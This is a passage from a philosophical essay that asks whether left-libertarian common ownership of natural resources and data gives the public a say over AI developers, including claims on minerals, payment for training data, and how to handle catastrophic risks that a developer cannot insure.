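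But the comparison is weaker than it looks. When the parents' rights end, the grown child takes over, and Steiner already has a reason for wanting her to own herself, whereas no one has a similar claim to a chip. In a footnote on livestock, he also observes that nature accounts for more of a herd when the farmer doesn't breed the animals. This suggests that the size of nature's contribution matters, at least when the product isn't a person.

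The fact that minerals are indispensable to a chip does not justify giving their owners control over it, because engineers, machine tools and clean water are indispensable too. If every indispensable contributor had control over the finished chip, one might demand that the developer run it while another demanded that she switch it off. Steiner requires that everyone's duties be jointly performable, so he could not give all of them control. He would need a reason to prefer the owners of the ore to the engineers, and the fact that the ore came first is a weak reason.

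Ore and coal make up a far larger part of the cost of steel than minerals do of the cost of a chip. If natural content gave the public control over products, the public would have more control over a girder, a kitchen knife or a printing press than over a frontier model. Measuring energy instead of ore would change the ranking without making it more sensible. According to ERRA's summary of an IEA report, the United States is forecast to use more electricity by 2030 to process data than to produce steel, aluminium, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined. Data centres would then rank first, but an aluminium smelter would still rank above a small, efficient laboratory training a dangerous model.

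Suppose a hospital buys a thousand servers to read X-rays, and a laboratory next door buys a thousand identical ones to design pathogens. Both sets of servers contain the same minerals and draw power from the same grid, so the public has the same claim on both. Anyone who wants to stop the laboratory but not the hospital has to object to what the laboratory is doing with its servers, rather than to the natural resources they use.

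### Why single out natural resources?

Armstrong thinks that egalitarians should not single out natural resources, which he calls "tremendously important, but nothing special". People inherit many other advantages that they did nothing to earn, such as a fortune, a famous forebear's copyrights, or a native language that opens up good jobs. If it is unfair for one person to have more oil through luck, these advantages seem just as unfair. He adds that dividing natural resources equally could make matters worse, since it would take money from Nigeria, which has a lot of oil and many poor people, and give some of it to Switzerland.

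The Swiss example depends on what counts as a natural resource. City land in a rich country can be worth far more than an oilfield of the same size, as the prices in Northern Virginia suggest. If the whole site value of such land counts, Switzerland might hold more than its share. Armstrong's general point does not depend on the example, though, because a poor person who holds valuable land could still owe money to a rich person who holds none.

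Armstrong allows that there may be practical reasons for taxing natural resources first. Governments can measure them fairly easily, and such taxes discourage work less than others do. But this doesn't settle who should receive the money. He would first secure the resources that people need for their basic rights, then spend most of the remaining proceeds on the world's poorest people, for example on disease control and primary schools. He would also let someone take more than an equal share of a resource if this reduced inequality overall.

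Steiner answers that artifacts already belong to the people who made them or received them from the makers, so nobody else may divide them up. Natural resources have no maker, and in his view each person is owed an equal share of their value as redress from those who take more than their share. That share therefore need not make everyone's life equally good. He accepts that talented people should help the less fortunate, but thinks that forcing them to would infringe their self-ownership.

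This explains why a left-libertarian would start with land and ore, but it will only persuade someone who already accepts strong rights over artifacts. Armstrong also finds a weak point in Steiner's proposal to share out what people leave when they die, which includes houses, poems and shares in telecommunications companies. People who are now dead made these things, so Steiner must either call them natural resources or admit that justice covers some artifacts too. The second answer seems more honest, and it would matter for AI, because a founder's shares would be worth far more than the ore in her data centres.

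Armstrong's criticism applies less to Otsuka and Vallentyne, although he lists them with Steiner as supporters of equal shares. On their view, a person with poor opportunities can claim a larger part of the world's resources, which is close to what Armstrong proposes. But their view allows the money to come only from natural resources or from people who took too much of them, while Armstrong is willing to consider the whole range of people's advantages. That restriction is serious if resource rent makes up only a few percent of what an AI developer spends.

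Armstrong gives people a firmer claim than Steiner does in one respect. He holds that everyone is entitled to enough of any resource that their basic rights require and that has no substitute, such as fresh water and clean air. A developer presumably could not satisfy that entitlement by paying the going rate for water. A town could therefore object if a developer planned to drain its only aquifer, however much she offered. The same entitlement would give the town no grounds to object to a dangerous model that used air cooling and solar power from elsewhere.

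## Whether shared data can belong to everyone

People made almost everything in a training set, including the novels, photographs and search queries. For a left-libertarian, the data therefore consists of artifacts. These belong to their makers or to whoever acquired them from the makers, so the public as such has no claim to them.

A lot of money depends on whether this obstacle can be overcome. Resource rent makes up perhaps a few percent of the cost of a large data centre, whereas data could account for much more of a model's value. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, cites a study by Kandpal and Raffel, who found that the training texts would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for producing them. Williams infers that the texts are responsible for most of the model's value, but this doesn't follow. Commissioning every book a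 doctor has learned from would also be very expensive, yet nobody concludes that the books' authors produced most of the value of her work. The cost of replacing the texts reflects the work that went into them rather than what anyone owes for using them.

### Works of the dead

Abandoned artifacts are an exception, because left-libertarians treat them like natural resources. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* gives the example of the estate of a monk who has renounced all his possessions. Steiner and Vallentyne also hold that dead people have no rights, since they can no longer choose or experience anything. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can leave a bequest. Whatever a person owns when she dies becomes an abandoned artifact and joins the resources that belong to everyone.

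If a novelist still owned the rights to her books when she died, those rights would pass to the common pool. Copyright law in many countries keeps them private for another seventy years, so the theory would give the public more than the law does. Language would also belong in the pool, because most of the people who coined its words are dead and never claimed to own them.

But an author can easily keep her books out of the pool. While she is alive, she can give her daughter a conditional right to them that takes effect when she dies. Steiner and Vallentyne call this a quasi-bequest, and they allow it because the author immediately loses the right to sell or destroy what she has promised. They concede that almost any real bequest could take this form. An author who has sold her rights to a publisher has no rights left to abandon when she dies, and the publisher may exist indefinitely. The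 rule also leaves out everything that living people own, which probably includes most of the text on the web.

It is also doubtful whether a left-libertarian should recognise copyright at all. My copyright in a poem stops you from copying it onto your own paper, so it limits your ownership of the paper. Steiner, who thinks rights should be rights over separate things, would have to explain how I can have full rights over the poem while you have full rights over the paper. If he rejected copyright, his view would allow anyone to copy a published poem, even while the poet was alive.

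Even when a text belongs to everyone, the public may have no rent to collect, because copying the text leaves it available to others. Economists call such goods non-rival. Suppose a dead writer's archive is worth 2 a year to each of the ten people in the earlier example. The developer trains a model on a copy, and her nine neighbours can still read the archive. Nobody would pay rent for something anyone can copy for free, so her net payment stays at 30. She has also left "enough and as good" for the others, as the Lockean proviso requires.

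The result changes if she closes the archive. Suppose she gets hold of the only copy and charges each neighbour 2 a year to read it. Exclusive control is then worth 20 a year, made up of 18 in fees and 2 from her own use. The rent of her holdings rises from 40 to 60 and the total from 100 to 120, so she now owes

60 − 120/10 = 48.

This is 18 more than before, which is exactly what her neighbours now pay her in fees.

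Suppose instead that she leaves the archive open but fills it with convincing forgeries, so that it is worth only 1 to each person. Although she has claimed nothing, she must still pay under the proviso on use for degrading more than her fair share. She has destroyed 10 of the archive's value and still enjoys 1, for a total of 11. Her fair share was 2, so she owes 9, or 1 to each neighbour.

None of these cases allows the neighbours to stop her from training the model. If the artifacts were abandoned, the neighbours get at most a share, and only if she closes or spoils the archive.

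She might not have to pay that share in money. Steiner and Vallentyne suggest that knowledge and technology left for everyone to use can make up for using too much of the natural world. A developer who owed her neighbours 9 could therefore offer to release a useful model that anyone could copy. If the model were dangerous, releasing it might settle her debt and also spread the danger. To avoid this, the neighbours would have to deduct the expected harm from the model's value.

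### Language and behaviour as parts of nature

Steiner calls inherited genetic information natural because it came down to us from creatures that were neither persons nor made things. The human capacity for language may be natural in this sense too. But a particular language such as English is not, because people coined its words and worked out its idioms, even though each child who inherits it did nothing to create it.

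Training data doesn't become a natural resource just because speakers never meant to produce it. A carpenter doesn't mean to make sawdust, but it comes from her wood and her work, and she may sell it.

Language doesn't become natural just because a developer finds it already there. Steiner rejects similar reasoning about talent. Rawls treated the abilities that people have from childhood as a matter of circumstance, like the weather. Steiner replies that children don't choose their abilities, but other people's choices do much to shape them, as when parents pay for music lessons and teachers spend long hours in classrooms. The text a developer finds on the web may likewise come to her by luck, but it is still the product of other people's choices.

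Facts about how people behave are harder to classify. If I write down that most of my neighbours leave for work at eight, the pattern I have recorded consists entirely of their choices, yet none of them made it the way a carpenter makes a chair. They would also struggle to object as self-owners, because watching people doesn't physically affect their bodies. (A company that records what people do on their own phones is using the phones, and needs their permission for that.) My written record is an artifact that I made, but the pattern itself seems to be neither an artifact nor a natural resource, and left-libertarians have no obvious rule for it.

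Steiner's examples of what nature covers include rainfall, oil deposits and "crowded and less crowded cyberspace locations". He doesn't explain the last, which seems out of place because people built the internet. He may be thinking of a web address as like a plot of city land, whose value depends mostly on what surrounds it. A forum where many people already gather is worth far more than an identical empty one, whoever wrote the software.

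If so, the public might have a better claim to the platforms where companies collect data than to the data itself, because two companies can hold copies of the same posts but can't both run the one forum where everyone gathers. A company that runs a popular search engine or social network would then owe rent on its position, as a landowner owes rent on a site, but this would again give the public only a share.

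Steiner's treatment of genes also shows that he doesn't think non-rivalry always rules out a charge. He would tax parents for using valuable genes, even though having a child leaves everyone else's genes unchanged. He doesn't address the point, but a likely reason is that other people can't get those genes for their own children. By the same reasoning, a company that kept a valuable collection of natural information to itself might owe something for it, though most training data isn't natural.

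### Risse and the free sea

Risse, whose criticism of left-libertarianism came up earlier, also argues that data should be under collective control. In *Data as Social Facts*, Risse (2023) begins with the point that data is valuable for the patterns it reveals across millions of people, since one person's clicks are worth almost nothing. A pattern, as he defines it, is that under the social conditions of a given country, people with certain features will do a certain thing in certain circumstances with probability *p*. For example, people who have just moved house might order a pizza on their first evening with probability 0.4. He calls these patterns social facts, a term he takes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who found that suicide rates differed between religious communities.

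Risse is thinking mainly of companies that predict what customers and voters will do, but his definition also fits language models quite well. As Botero Arcila explains in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, these models take a sequence of words and predict the next one. In effect, a model has learned that after certain words, people write a certain other word with probability *p*.

Risse rejects the popular comparison between data and oil. Oil is scarce, and only one person can burn a given barrel, whereas many people can use the same data. The comparison also suggests that data lies in the ground for whoever extracts it, although people's activities produce it.

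Risse prefers to compare data with the sea. In *The Free Sea* (1609), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that no one could own the high seas, and Risse finds three reasons for this in the book.

- One person's use of the sea does not interfere with anyone else's.
- Everyone benefits from trade if the sea stays open.
- Nobody can occupy water in the way that a person occupies land, where her presence keeps others off.

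Risse admits that the first reason no longer holds for the sea, because modern fleets can overfish it. He thinks all three reasons work better for ideas, since one person can understand an idea without stopping anyone else from understanding it. He then applies them to patterns in data.

Grotius could start from the belief that God gave the earth to humanity in common, so anyone who wanted to make part of it private had to justify doing so. Risse has no such starting point for data, because he accepts that social facts are "human creations through and through". He argues instead that a great many people created them over a long time and that it makes no sense to measure what each contributed, so no one person or company may claim all the proceeds. Companies that collect and analyse data should receive fair compensation and some incentive to continue, but not unlimited and exclusive control.

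This is a good argument against exclusive ownership, because a company that discovers a pattern in people's behaviour did not create the behaviour. It is weaker as an argument that the pattern belongs to everyone. On Long's account of public property, the pattern would belong at most to the people whose behaviour produced it. Risse himself suggests in a footnote that the people who created a social fact might sometimes be able to fend off claims from people who had no share in creating it.

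Grotius's reasons also do little to support a public veto. If the sea is free, nobody may stop a ship from crossing it. Katz (2018), in *Data governance in a digital age*, recalls that the Dutch wanted to trade where Spain and Portugal claimed a right to exclude them, and uses Grotius to question exclusion from data too. Common use of this kind would allow a developer to train a model on any data she could reach. Grotius's point about occupation is weaker for data than Risse suggests. Nobody can occupy a pattern, but a company can keep the records that reveal it on a private server, and Botero Arcila notes that data is excludable for this sort of reason.

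Risse wants more than open access: he thinks patterns should be under collective control by default, exercised through democratic institutions, with individuals' rights worked out afterwards. This could give the public a say, but it is less clear from his three examples how he expects the public to use it. In one, the way a person types shows that she is developing a muscle disease, and insurers buy the information. Risse would forbid the sale, but on grounds of privacy, which he says would override collective control. In another, a bookseller learns from a customer's reading habits that she might like a new book, and Risse would let other sellers have the data too. In the last, a campaign learns which voters it could persuade, and he would again share the data widely.

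In these examples, collective control gives more people access to data. This is a sensible remedy for monopoly, but it could make a dangerous model more likely. If developers could use laboratory records to train a model to design pathogens, sharing the records would help more of them build such a model. A democratic body could vote to withhold those records, and this would be a more precise safeguard than withholding copper, which goes into both harmless and dangerous machines. But the body would need the power to exclude people, and Grotius's reasons count against that power.

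Risse considers the objection that social facts don't match national borders, since some hold across many countries and others only for a group within one country. He replies that states are still the most plausible place to apply his limits, and that they will need to coordinate internationally.

The other objection is that a shopkeeper who has kept a diary of what her customers like would have to share it with a rival who opens next door, which would be absurd. Risse replies by quoting Senator John Sherman, who defended his 1890 antitrust bill by saying that there had always been monopolies, but never "such giants as in our day". Risse argues that regulators should prevent a few companies from controlling most data and can leave the shopkeeper alone.

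The reply is reasonable as policy, but it weakens the argument from ownership. The shopkeeper's diary and a giant company's database both record facts that many people created together. If that origin made the database public property, it should make the diary public property too. The company differs from the shopkeeper in its power, and a government can restrict that power without owning the data.

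It is also unclear how much collective ownership of data would give each person. According to Olsthoorn's *Common ownership of the earth and the social contract*, Risse wrote in his earlier work on the earth that co-owners should have an equal opportunity to satisfy their basic needs from what they own. If collective ownership of data meant only this, most people could claim very little, since few basic needs depend on having training data.

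### Paying people for their data

Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues start from the individual user. They observe that companies usually treat data as capital they created by watching people, and propose treating it at least partly as users' labour. They expect the dominant buyers of data to resist because they have benefited from getting it free, and suggest that competition, regulation or a movement of data workers could counter this resistance. Phenomenal World (2020) calls such reforms "propertarian" because their premise is that the injustice comes from missing property or labour rights.

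This argument should appeal to a libertarian more than any other argument about data, because people who own themselves own their labour. But for the same reason, the payment belongs to the people who did the work. A prolific blogger could claim more than someone who posts once a year, and a person who has never produced any text or data could claim nothing. The public might tax the payments, but it would have no claim of its own.

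Non-rivalry matters less here than it did for abandoned texts. A worker's claim to her wages depends on an agreement, or on her right to have refused one, whether or not her employer used something up. If someone has published a post for anyone to read, a developer who reads it has not forced her to work.

Risse makes two further objections. If companies paid people for the time it took to produce their data, the payments would be tiny and would have little to do with what the companies earned. One person's data also reveals a lot about the people she is connected with, so it is not clear that she alone should sell it.

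Each contribution is also hard to value. Suppose ten people each have a set of photographs, and a developer needs any five sets to train a model that earns 100. If one person withdraws, the developer loses nothing, so each person's contribution seems to be worth 0, even though she would earn nothing without any of the photographs. According to Botero Arcila, OpenAI made a similar point when the New York Times sued it, arguing that no single source contributes meaningfully to training its models.

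One solution is to imagine the ten people joining in every possible order and to credit the full 100 to whoever brings the fifth set, because that set makes the model possible. Each person comes fifth in a tenth of the orders, so each receives an average of 10. This average is called the Shapley value. The photographers receive the whole 100 only because the example leaves out the engineers and chips that the developer also needs.

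The same example shows that one person can achieve little by refusing. If five people withdrew, the developer would still have enough photographs. She would have to negotiate only if six refused together. Contributors' labour can therefore support their claim to a say, but they have to organise to make it effective, and they would be acting for themselves rather than for the public.

Some contributors already have a limited legal right to refuse the use of their work. As Botero Arcila explains, a 2019 European Union directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights-holder has opted out. A novelist can keep her books out of a training set, but the directive gives no such right to people who own no copyright.

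Markets may not put these rights to their best use. *The Economics of Ownership, Access and Trade in Digital Data* shows that when data is non-rival, who owns it at first affects society's welfare as well as private gains, and bargaining does not necessarily produce the best result. Savona (2026), in *Data value and data governance*, argues that the value of data has become concentrated and calls for that value to be shared fairly among firms, individuals and public bodies. The labour argument could justify giving individuals a share, but a share for public bodies needs some other basis.

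A "commons-rent tax" proposed in June 2026 would raise money for the public without pricing each contribution. The tax authority would presume that part of the profit from a highly capable model came from shared data, and the developer could reduce the taxable amount by showing that she had licensed her data. Suppose such a model earns $10 billion a year in profit and the presumed part is half, a figure the proposal offers only as a placeholder. The taxable amount would be $5 billion, falling to $2.5 billion if she showed that half of the data responsible for the model's abilities came from licensed or similarly governed sources. She would have to explain more for a more capable model, and independent auditors would check her evidence, which would include experiments to find out how much each source had mattered.

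This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about her own training data. The proceeds would go to public funds, perhaps including an international one. But a left-libertarian would have trouble justifying the tax as rent on a common resource. Under the equal-share view, people owe others for what those others give up, and if everyone can still use the texts, nobody has given up anything. The tax also gives the public no say over which models developers train. A developer who had licensed all her data could train a dangerous model and owe almost nothing.

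### Closing or spoiling the commons

Data that anyone can copy may still need protection from people who close it off or spoil it. Williams argues that AI could do to the scientific literature what enclosure did to English common land. Local lords owned that land, but villagers had rights to graze animals and gather firewood there. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners turned most of it into fully private property, and the villagers lost those rights. Williams regards enclosure as theft and calls AI companies "defectors", who take from a commons for private gain.

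The comparison has an obvious weakness, which Williams partly acknowledges by saying that the two kinds of enclosure work differently. A villager could not graze her cow on a fenced field, but a scientist can still read a paper after a developer has trained a model on it. Williams has a stronger argument about "slop spam", floods of poor AI-generated material that wear down the institutions the literature depends on. If AI-written submissions doubled the number of papers and peer reviewers worked the same hours, each paper would get half as much attention.

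*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same distinction more generally. Copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, but the people who curate, document and host it have limited time and equipment. The part of the commons that a developer can use up is therefore mostly labour and machines, which belong to particular people. If reviewers are overworked, their complaint is about their labour and doesn't depend on co-owning nature.

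Readers may also have a complaint. Steiner and Vallentyne discuss Mack's example of people who encircle someone without touching her. They don't claim to own the ground, but she can't leave without pushing through them. This case is one of Steiner and Vallentyne's reasons for adopting the proviso on use. Readers are in a somewhat similar position if there are thousands of forgeries of dead authors' works, since the originals still exist but readers can hardly find them. The proviso on use could require compensation here, as it did when the developer spoiled the archive.

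The proviso helps less if AI discourages people from writing anything new. Botero Arcila reports the New York Times's argument that chatbots threaten independent journalism by competing with the newspapers they copied from. Everyone might be worse off if that happened, but Steiner and Vallentyne require people to leave others a fair share of the resources that exist, and they deny any duty to invest so that later generations will be better off than the present one. A developer who puts a newspaper out of business has not taken its future articles from a common pool, because nobody has written them yet.

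Companies other than AI developers sometimes close off data too. Botero Arcila describes how Reddit, a discussion site, changed its terms to require a separate agreement for commercial use, most likely for a fee. This may keep its users' posts out of some models, but Reddit decides who may have the posts, even though the users wrote them. If any of those posts belonged to everyone, Reddit would be in the same position as the developer who charged her neighbours to read the archive.

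Garrido-Merchán proposes that the communities that produce data should govern it themselves, instead of leaving it to companies or the state. He builds on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, in some cases for centuries. She found that the arrangements that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, ways of monitoring members, and penalties that increased with the seriousness of the offence. Most people affected by the rules could also help change them.

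Some institutions for data already work along these lines. In a data trust, a trustee manages pooled data in the interests of the people it came from. A data cooperative belongs to its members, much as a credit union does. Under the CARE principles, Indigenous communities, as well as individuals, should control their data. Bodies like these could give people a say over risky AI, for instance by refusing a developer access to medical records until outside experts had tested her model.

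But they could do so only because the data did not belong to everyone. Botero Arcila points out that the commons Ostrom studied depend on the members' right to exclude outsiders. She contrasts them with open commons, such as Wikipedia, which anyone may use on the same terms. In an open commons, no one can turn a developer away. If all 8 billion people belonged to a single closed commons, they could in principle turn developers away, but they would face the same difficulties over consent as joint owners of the earth.

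People can leave something open and still attach a condition to it, as some programmers do with free software. Under the GNU General Public License, which Williams discusses, anyone may use and change a program, but anyone who releases a modified version must use the same licence. The condition passes from one user to the next, which would be very hard to arrange with ore. Programmers could add a similar condition about safety testing, but it would bind a developer who trained a model on their code only if the law treated the model as derived from that code. Programmers could set this condition because they hold the copyright, so members of the public who wanted it would have to persuade them to include it.

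## Whether payment is enough when the risk is catastrophic

A rule of payment works only if the person who does the damage can pay for it. If a developer's model could destroy far more than she owns, or kill the people she would owe compensation, other people might be entitled to demand something from her before she starts. This might hold even on the views of Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne, who let her use natural resources without asking permission. None of the three draws this conclusion, but Steiner and Vallentyne supply the premise about ability to pay.

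### From taking to ruining

In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne say they were both mistaken to limit only what people appropriate. They imagine a person in a densely populated world who claims no property but destroys natural resources on a massive scale. She breaks no rule about appropriation, and neither does a generation that claims no land but pollutes and deforests so much of it that its successors have miserable opportunities. Steiner and Vallentyne now think both cases are unjust, so they adopt a proviso on use.

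Mack had already argued for a limit on use in *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), partly from the case of the encircled person described earlier. If the people around her may stand where they are, they keep all their rights over their bodies, and she has to wait until they choose to leave. The natural remedy is to let her out, since she should not have to stay trapped and claim compensation. So people who wrongfully use unowned ground can apparently lose some of their protection against force, as well as owe money.

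Eric Roark defends the proviso on use in his book *Removing the Commons*, and Kolers's review explains the main argument. If I fence off a spring, you lose the moral liberty to drink from it, because you would be trespassing. If I poison the spring, you keep the moral liberty but lose the effective liberty, because you can't safely drink. Excessive appropriation is objectionable because it leaves too little for others to use, and poisoning has the same result. Vallentyne follows Roark on this point.

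Steiner and Vallentyne also limit how much a person may ruin. They think it is too weak to require only that she leave everyone enough for a decent life. If nature could give everyone a wonderful life, they argue, nobody should be free to devastate it until only decent lives are possible. Under their own rule, a person may not use an unowned resource if this harms anyone who ends up with less than an equally valuable opportunity to use resources.

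### When nobody can pay

A liability rule lets the developer act first because her neighbours will receive compensation later. For this to work, she must still have enough money to pay them after an accident, and they must still be alive and able to buy something useful with the money. In a catastrophe, all of these conditions could fail at once. Her neighbours would then have given up their control over the resources and received nothing in return.

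Roark's argument for allowing payment at all includes the same condition. According to Kolers, Roark considers a stricter proviso under which anyone who removes a resource must leave enough of exactly the same kind. He rejects it because it would stop a "super-genius" who could make everyone ten times better off if she were free to use most of the world's natural resources. An ambitious AI developer might describe herself similarly. But Roark lets the genius go ahead only if she makes a payment that leaves others enough and as good, so his example doesn't justify letting someone proceed who may be unable to pay.

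Invented figures for the ten-person world can illustrate how large the gap might be. Natural resources there rent for 100 a year, which at an interest rate of 5 percent makes them worth 2,000, or 200 for each person. Suppose the developer has savings of 300 and has not yet used any of her own share. Her new model has a one in a hundred chance of ruining resources worth 1,500. If that happened, 500 would remain for her nine neighbours, who are entitled to 1,800 between them. Even if she gave up her claim to what was left, she would owe them 1,300 and could pay only 300.

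If *p* is the probability of the accident, *L* the compensation she would owe and *A* the assets she could pay it from, the expected loss that nobody covers is

*p* × (*L* − *A*) = 0.01 × (1,300 − 300) = 10,

as long as *L* is larger than *A*. The expected compensation is 13, so about 77 percent of it is uncovered.

| Project | Chance of accident | Resources ruined | She would owe | She could pay | Expected compensation | Expected amount uncovered |
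|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky battery store | 1 in 10 | 330 | 130 | 130 | 13 | 0 |
| Dangerous model | 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 300 | 13 | 10 |
| Dangerous model whose failure also wipes out her savings | 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The battery store and the model impose the same expected loss on the neighbours, but only the store's owner can compensate them in full. Reducing the probability of harm from the model would shrink the expected loss, but 77 percent of it would still be uncovered, even at one chance in a million.

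The developer also has too little reason to be careful. If she expects a profit of 8 from the model before paying for damage, and expects to pay only 3, she will go ahead. She would stop if she had to cover the full 13.

These sums include only ruined resources. Dead neighbours could not receive compensation, and money might not help some survivors. Mack grants in a footnote that if a person's power to act on the world is essential to her welfare, nothing can compensate her for losing it.

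In *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources*, Dennis (2014) extends Steiner's equal shares to later generations. He would tax anyone who destroys or degrades natural resources, and spend the money on repairs and on things that later people are likely to value, such as medical research. He imagines Jill, who goes on a destructive rampage and has no money to pay for the damage. Dennis denies that her innocent contemporary John must pay instead, so the loss falls on the people Jill has deprived.

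Steiner and Vallentyne treat a comparable shortfall differently. They think the rest of society must provide a child's fair share of resources if the parents cannot. The same rule would make other people the developer's unpaid insurers. Whoever would bear the 1,000, whether her victims or other people, has good reason to want a say before she takes the risk.

### Security, prohibition or consent

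The developer could pay a deposit in advance to cover possible damage. Dennis suggests that buyers of goods made from scarce materials pay a deposit and get it back when they recycle the goods. He also thinks that people who probably damage another country's resources should compensate it now, on condition that it returns the money if the damage turns out to be smaller. The developer could deposit 1,300 and recover it once her model had proved safe. But she has only 300, so she would need an insurer for the rest.

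Insurance works well for cars. If a million drivers each have a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss of 1,000, there will be about a thousand accidents, and a premium of 1 from each driver pays for them. There is no such pool for the model. A fair premium for the uncovered part of its risk is 10, but an accident would cost the insurer 1,000. The insurer would need that much in reserve, in assets that the accident wouldn't destroy and that don't already belong to the victims. In a global catastrophe everyone is a victim, so the victims would be compensating themselves.

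She could instead limit the damage to what she can afford. If she ensured that the model could never ruin more than 500, she would owe at most 300, which she could pay. Her neighbours would then have reason to insist on proof, such as having outside experts test the limit before she ran the model. This would give them a say over how she works, but only until she had shown that she could cover the worst case.

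If she could neither cover the loss nor limit it, her neighbours might prohibit the project. Dennis comes closest to proposing this. He thinks governments should ban some activities because they could do so much harm that no tax on them would be high enough. One of his examples is risky new technology used outside the laboratory. He adds that we are not entitled to put later people's inheritance at risk merely to benefit ourselves. But he recognises that new technology may also benefit them, and he leaves open how to weigh that benefit against the risk. He addresses his argument to anyone who accepts equal shares of natural resources, and he doesn't mention AI in it.

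In his chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", Nozick asks whether people may forbid a risky act to someone who has neither the money nor the insurance to pay for the harm it might do. He hesitates because many ordinary actions put others at some risk, and a society that banned them whenever the person couldn't cover the possible harm would hardly be free. His compromise is that people may prohibit such an act but must compensate anyone the prohibition disadvantages. For example, if they stop an epileptic from driving, they should help with his taxi fares, but they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on his neighbours.

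Nozick uses the same reasoning to defend the state. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thinks people who enforce their own rights impose enormous risks on everyone nearby, so the dominant protection agency may stop them if it compensates them. Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that this defence fails at every step. But the problem of uncovered risk would also arise between two neighbours with no government.

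The developer seems closer to the roulette player than to the epileptic. Most people need to travel, whereas few need to train a frontier model, so stopping her would not deprive her of a normal life. The difference between cars and her model also helps with Nozick's worry about banning too much. Drivers can pool money to cover one another's accidents, so a society could require insurance for driving and prohibit only risks that no pool could cover.

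Finally, her neighbours could consent to bear the risk without compensation. But each can give up only his own claim, so a majority could not accept the risk for the others. Ten people might all agree, but eight billion never would, for the same reason that they could not unanimously approve a project as joint owners. So in practice, the developer of a potentially catastrophic model would have to limit the damage or stop.

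### Does a risk count before anything happens?

Steiner and Vallentyne assume that everybody knows what effects an action will have, but AI is difficult because its effects are uncertain. Under uncertainty, their proviso could apply either to what people can expect before the developer acts or to what they actually have afterwards. The argument for security or prohibition depends on which of these the proviso covers.

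Suppose it applies to expectations. A one in a hundred chance of ruining 1,500 uses up 15 in expectation. The developer's share is 200, so she owes nothing, whatever happens later. She could take up to a 13 percent chance of ruining three-quarters of the world without owing anyone anything, unless her neighbours count a chance of disaster as worse than its expected loss. Even if she had already used up her share, she could pay the 15 out of her savings. Payment would then be enough, because everyone would have received what they were owed before any accident happened.

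Steiner and Vallentyne give this view some support. In a footnote on gifts, they suggest that equal opportunity depends on people's initial chances, regardless of later luck. They also speculate that later generations can expect opportunities at least as good as ours, despite global warming, because they will inherit our knowledge and technology. A developer could similarly argue that if her model has a 99 percent chance of giving the world free technology worth 20, the expected gain of 19.8 exceeds the expected loss of 15.

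Vallentyne's later work supports the opposite view, because he treats the duty to leave a fair share as ongoing. The shares would then be recalculated after the accident, and the developer would owe the 1,300 that she cannot pay. This seems the better reading for catastrophes. The nine survivors would have to live on the remaining 500, and it would be strange to tell them that they had received their fair shares because the disaster had been unlikely. Unlike people who buy losing lottery tickets, they have grounds for complaint because they never agreed to take the risk.

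It doesn't follow that they may stop her beforehand. Vallentyne lists prior restraint among the enforcement rights an owner can have, but he holds that the idea of full ownership doesn't settle how strong those rights are. In one sentence in a list of unfinished topics, he mentions that he is working on a theory that would allow force only to minimise uncompensated harm from intrusions on people's rights. That theory would suit the argument, because stopping the dangerous model would prevent up to 1,000 of uncompensated loss, while stopping the battery store would prevent none.

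Nozick may allow another way to stop the developer. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, points out that Nozick treats rights as almost absolute but leaves open whether people may infringe them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". If they may, they could stop her without appealing to common ownership, even if she fully owned all the ore in her machines. But a developer might use the same exception to override other people's rights if she could show that only her model would prevent some other catastrophe.

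Knowing whom to stop is also harder when several developers create a danger together. Suppose five developers each publish a harmless component, and the components combined make a dangerous system. No single developer has ruined anything. Kolers finds a similar gap in Roark's theory, since one person who overuses the environment may leave everyone else's liberties intact, and the harm begins only when many people do it. Mack acknowledges the same difficulty in his own theory.

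### Future people and extinction

Later generations would suffer most from a ruined planet, but it is uncertain whether they have rights against us. Steiner and Vallentyne explain that libertarians have always based rights on the capacity to choose. On this choice theory, someone who does not yet exist has no rights, so perhaps the living owe her nothing as a matter of justice. Steiner and Vallentyne admit this is hard to accept in some cases. If I set a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who will come into existence tomorrow, I seem to wrong her, although she had no rights when I set it.

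A theory that says rights protect interests would cover future people more easily, because we can already affect the interests they will have. Libertarians avoid it because it might allow others to force an adult to stop smoking for his own good. Vallentyne therefore proposes a mixed theory, in which rights protect choices first and interests second. People who cannot yet choose would have rights based on their interests, while an adult's refusal would still be decisive.

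In 2012 he held that future people who are certain to exist have the same rights as the living, and described the case of merely possible people as much more complex. If a model might cause human extinction, every future person is merely possible. Dennis avoids part of the problem by giving an equal inheritance to whoever turns out to exist. This protects people born on a ruined planet, but nobody holds the entitlement if extinction prevents anyone from being born.

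On Steiner and Vallentyne's measure, extinction can improve the position of the living. In their example, resources are worth 90, ten people are alive now and twenty will arrive later, so each person's fair share is 90/30 = 3. If something prevented the twenty from existing, the fair share of each of the ten would rise to 90/10 = 9. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that no one has a right to come into existence, so this would not violate the rights of the twenty, although leaving them a badly damaged world would.

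Extinction would still wrong the people alive at the time. Whether a model killed them or made them sterile, it would do something to their bodies without their permission, and they can object to that whatever moral status future people have. Someone who thinks the loss of all later generations would also be a terrible wrong could appeal to a duty that we owe to nobody in particular, but Vallentyne doubts that such duties exist.

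### What self-ownership already forbids

If people can object to a dangerous model simply because they own themselves, they might not need any claim on natural resources. How far they can object depends on whether self-ownership is strict or loose, since the loose version does not settle a case when any one of the four conditions listed earlier holds. Vallentyne and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their conditions apply to it as follows.

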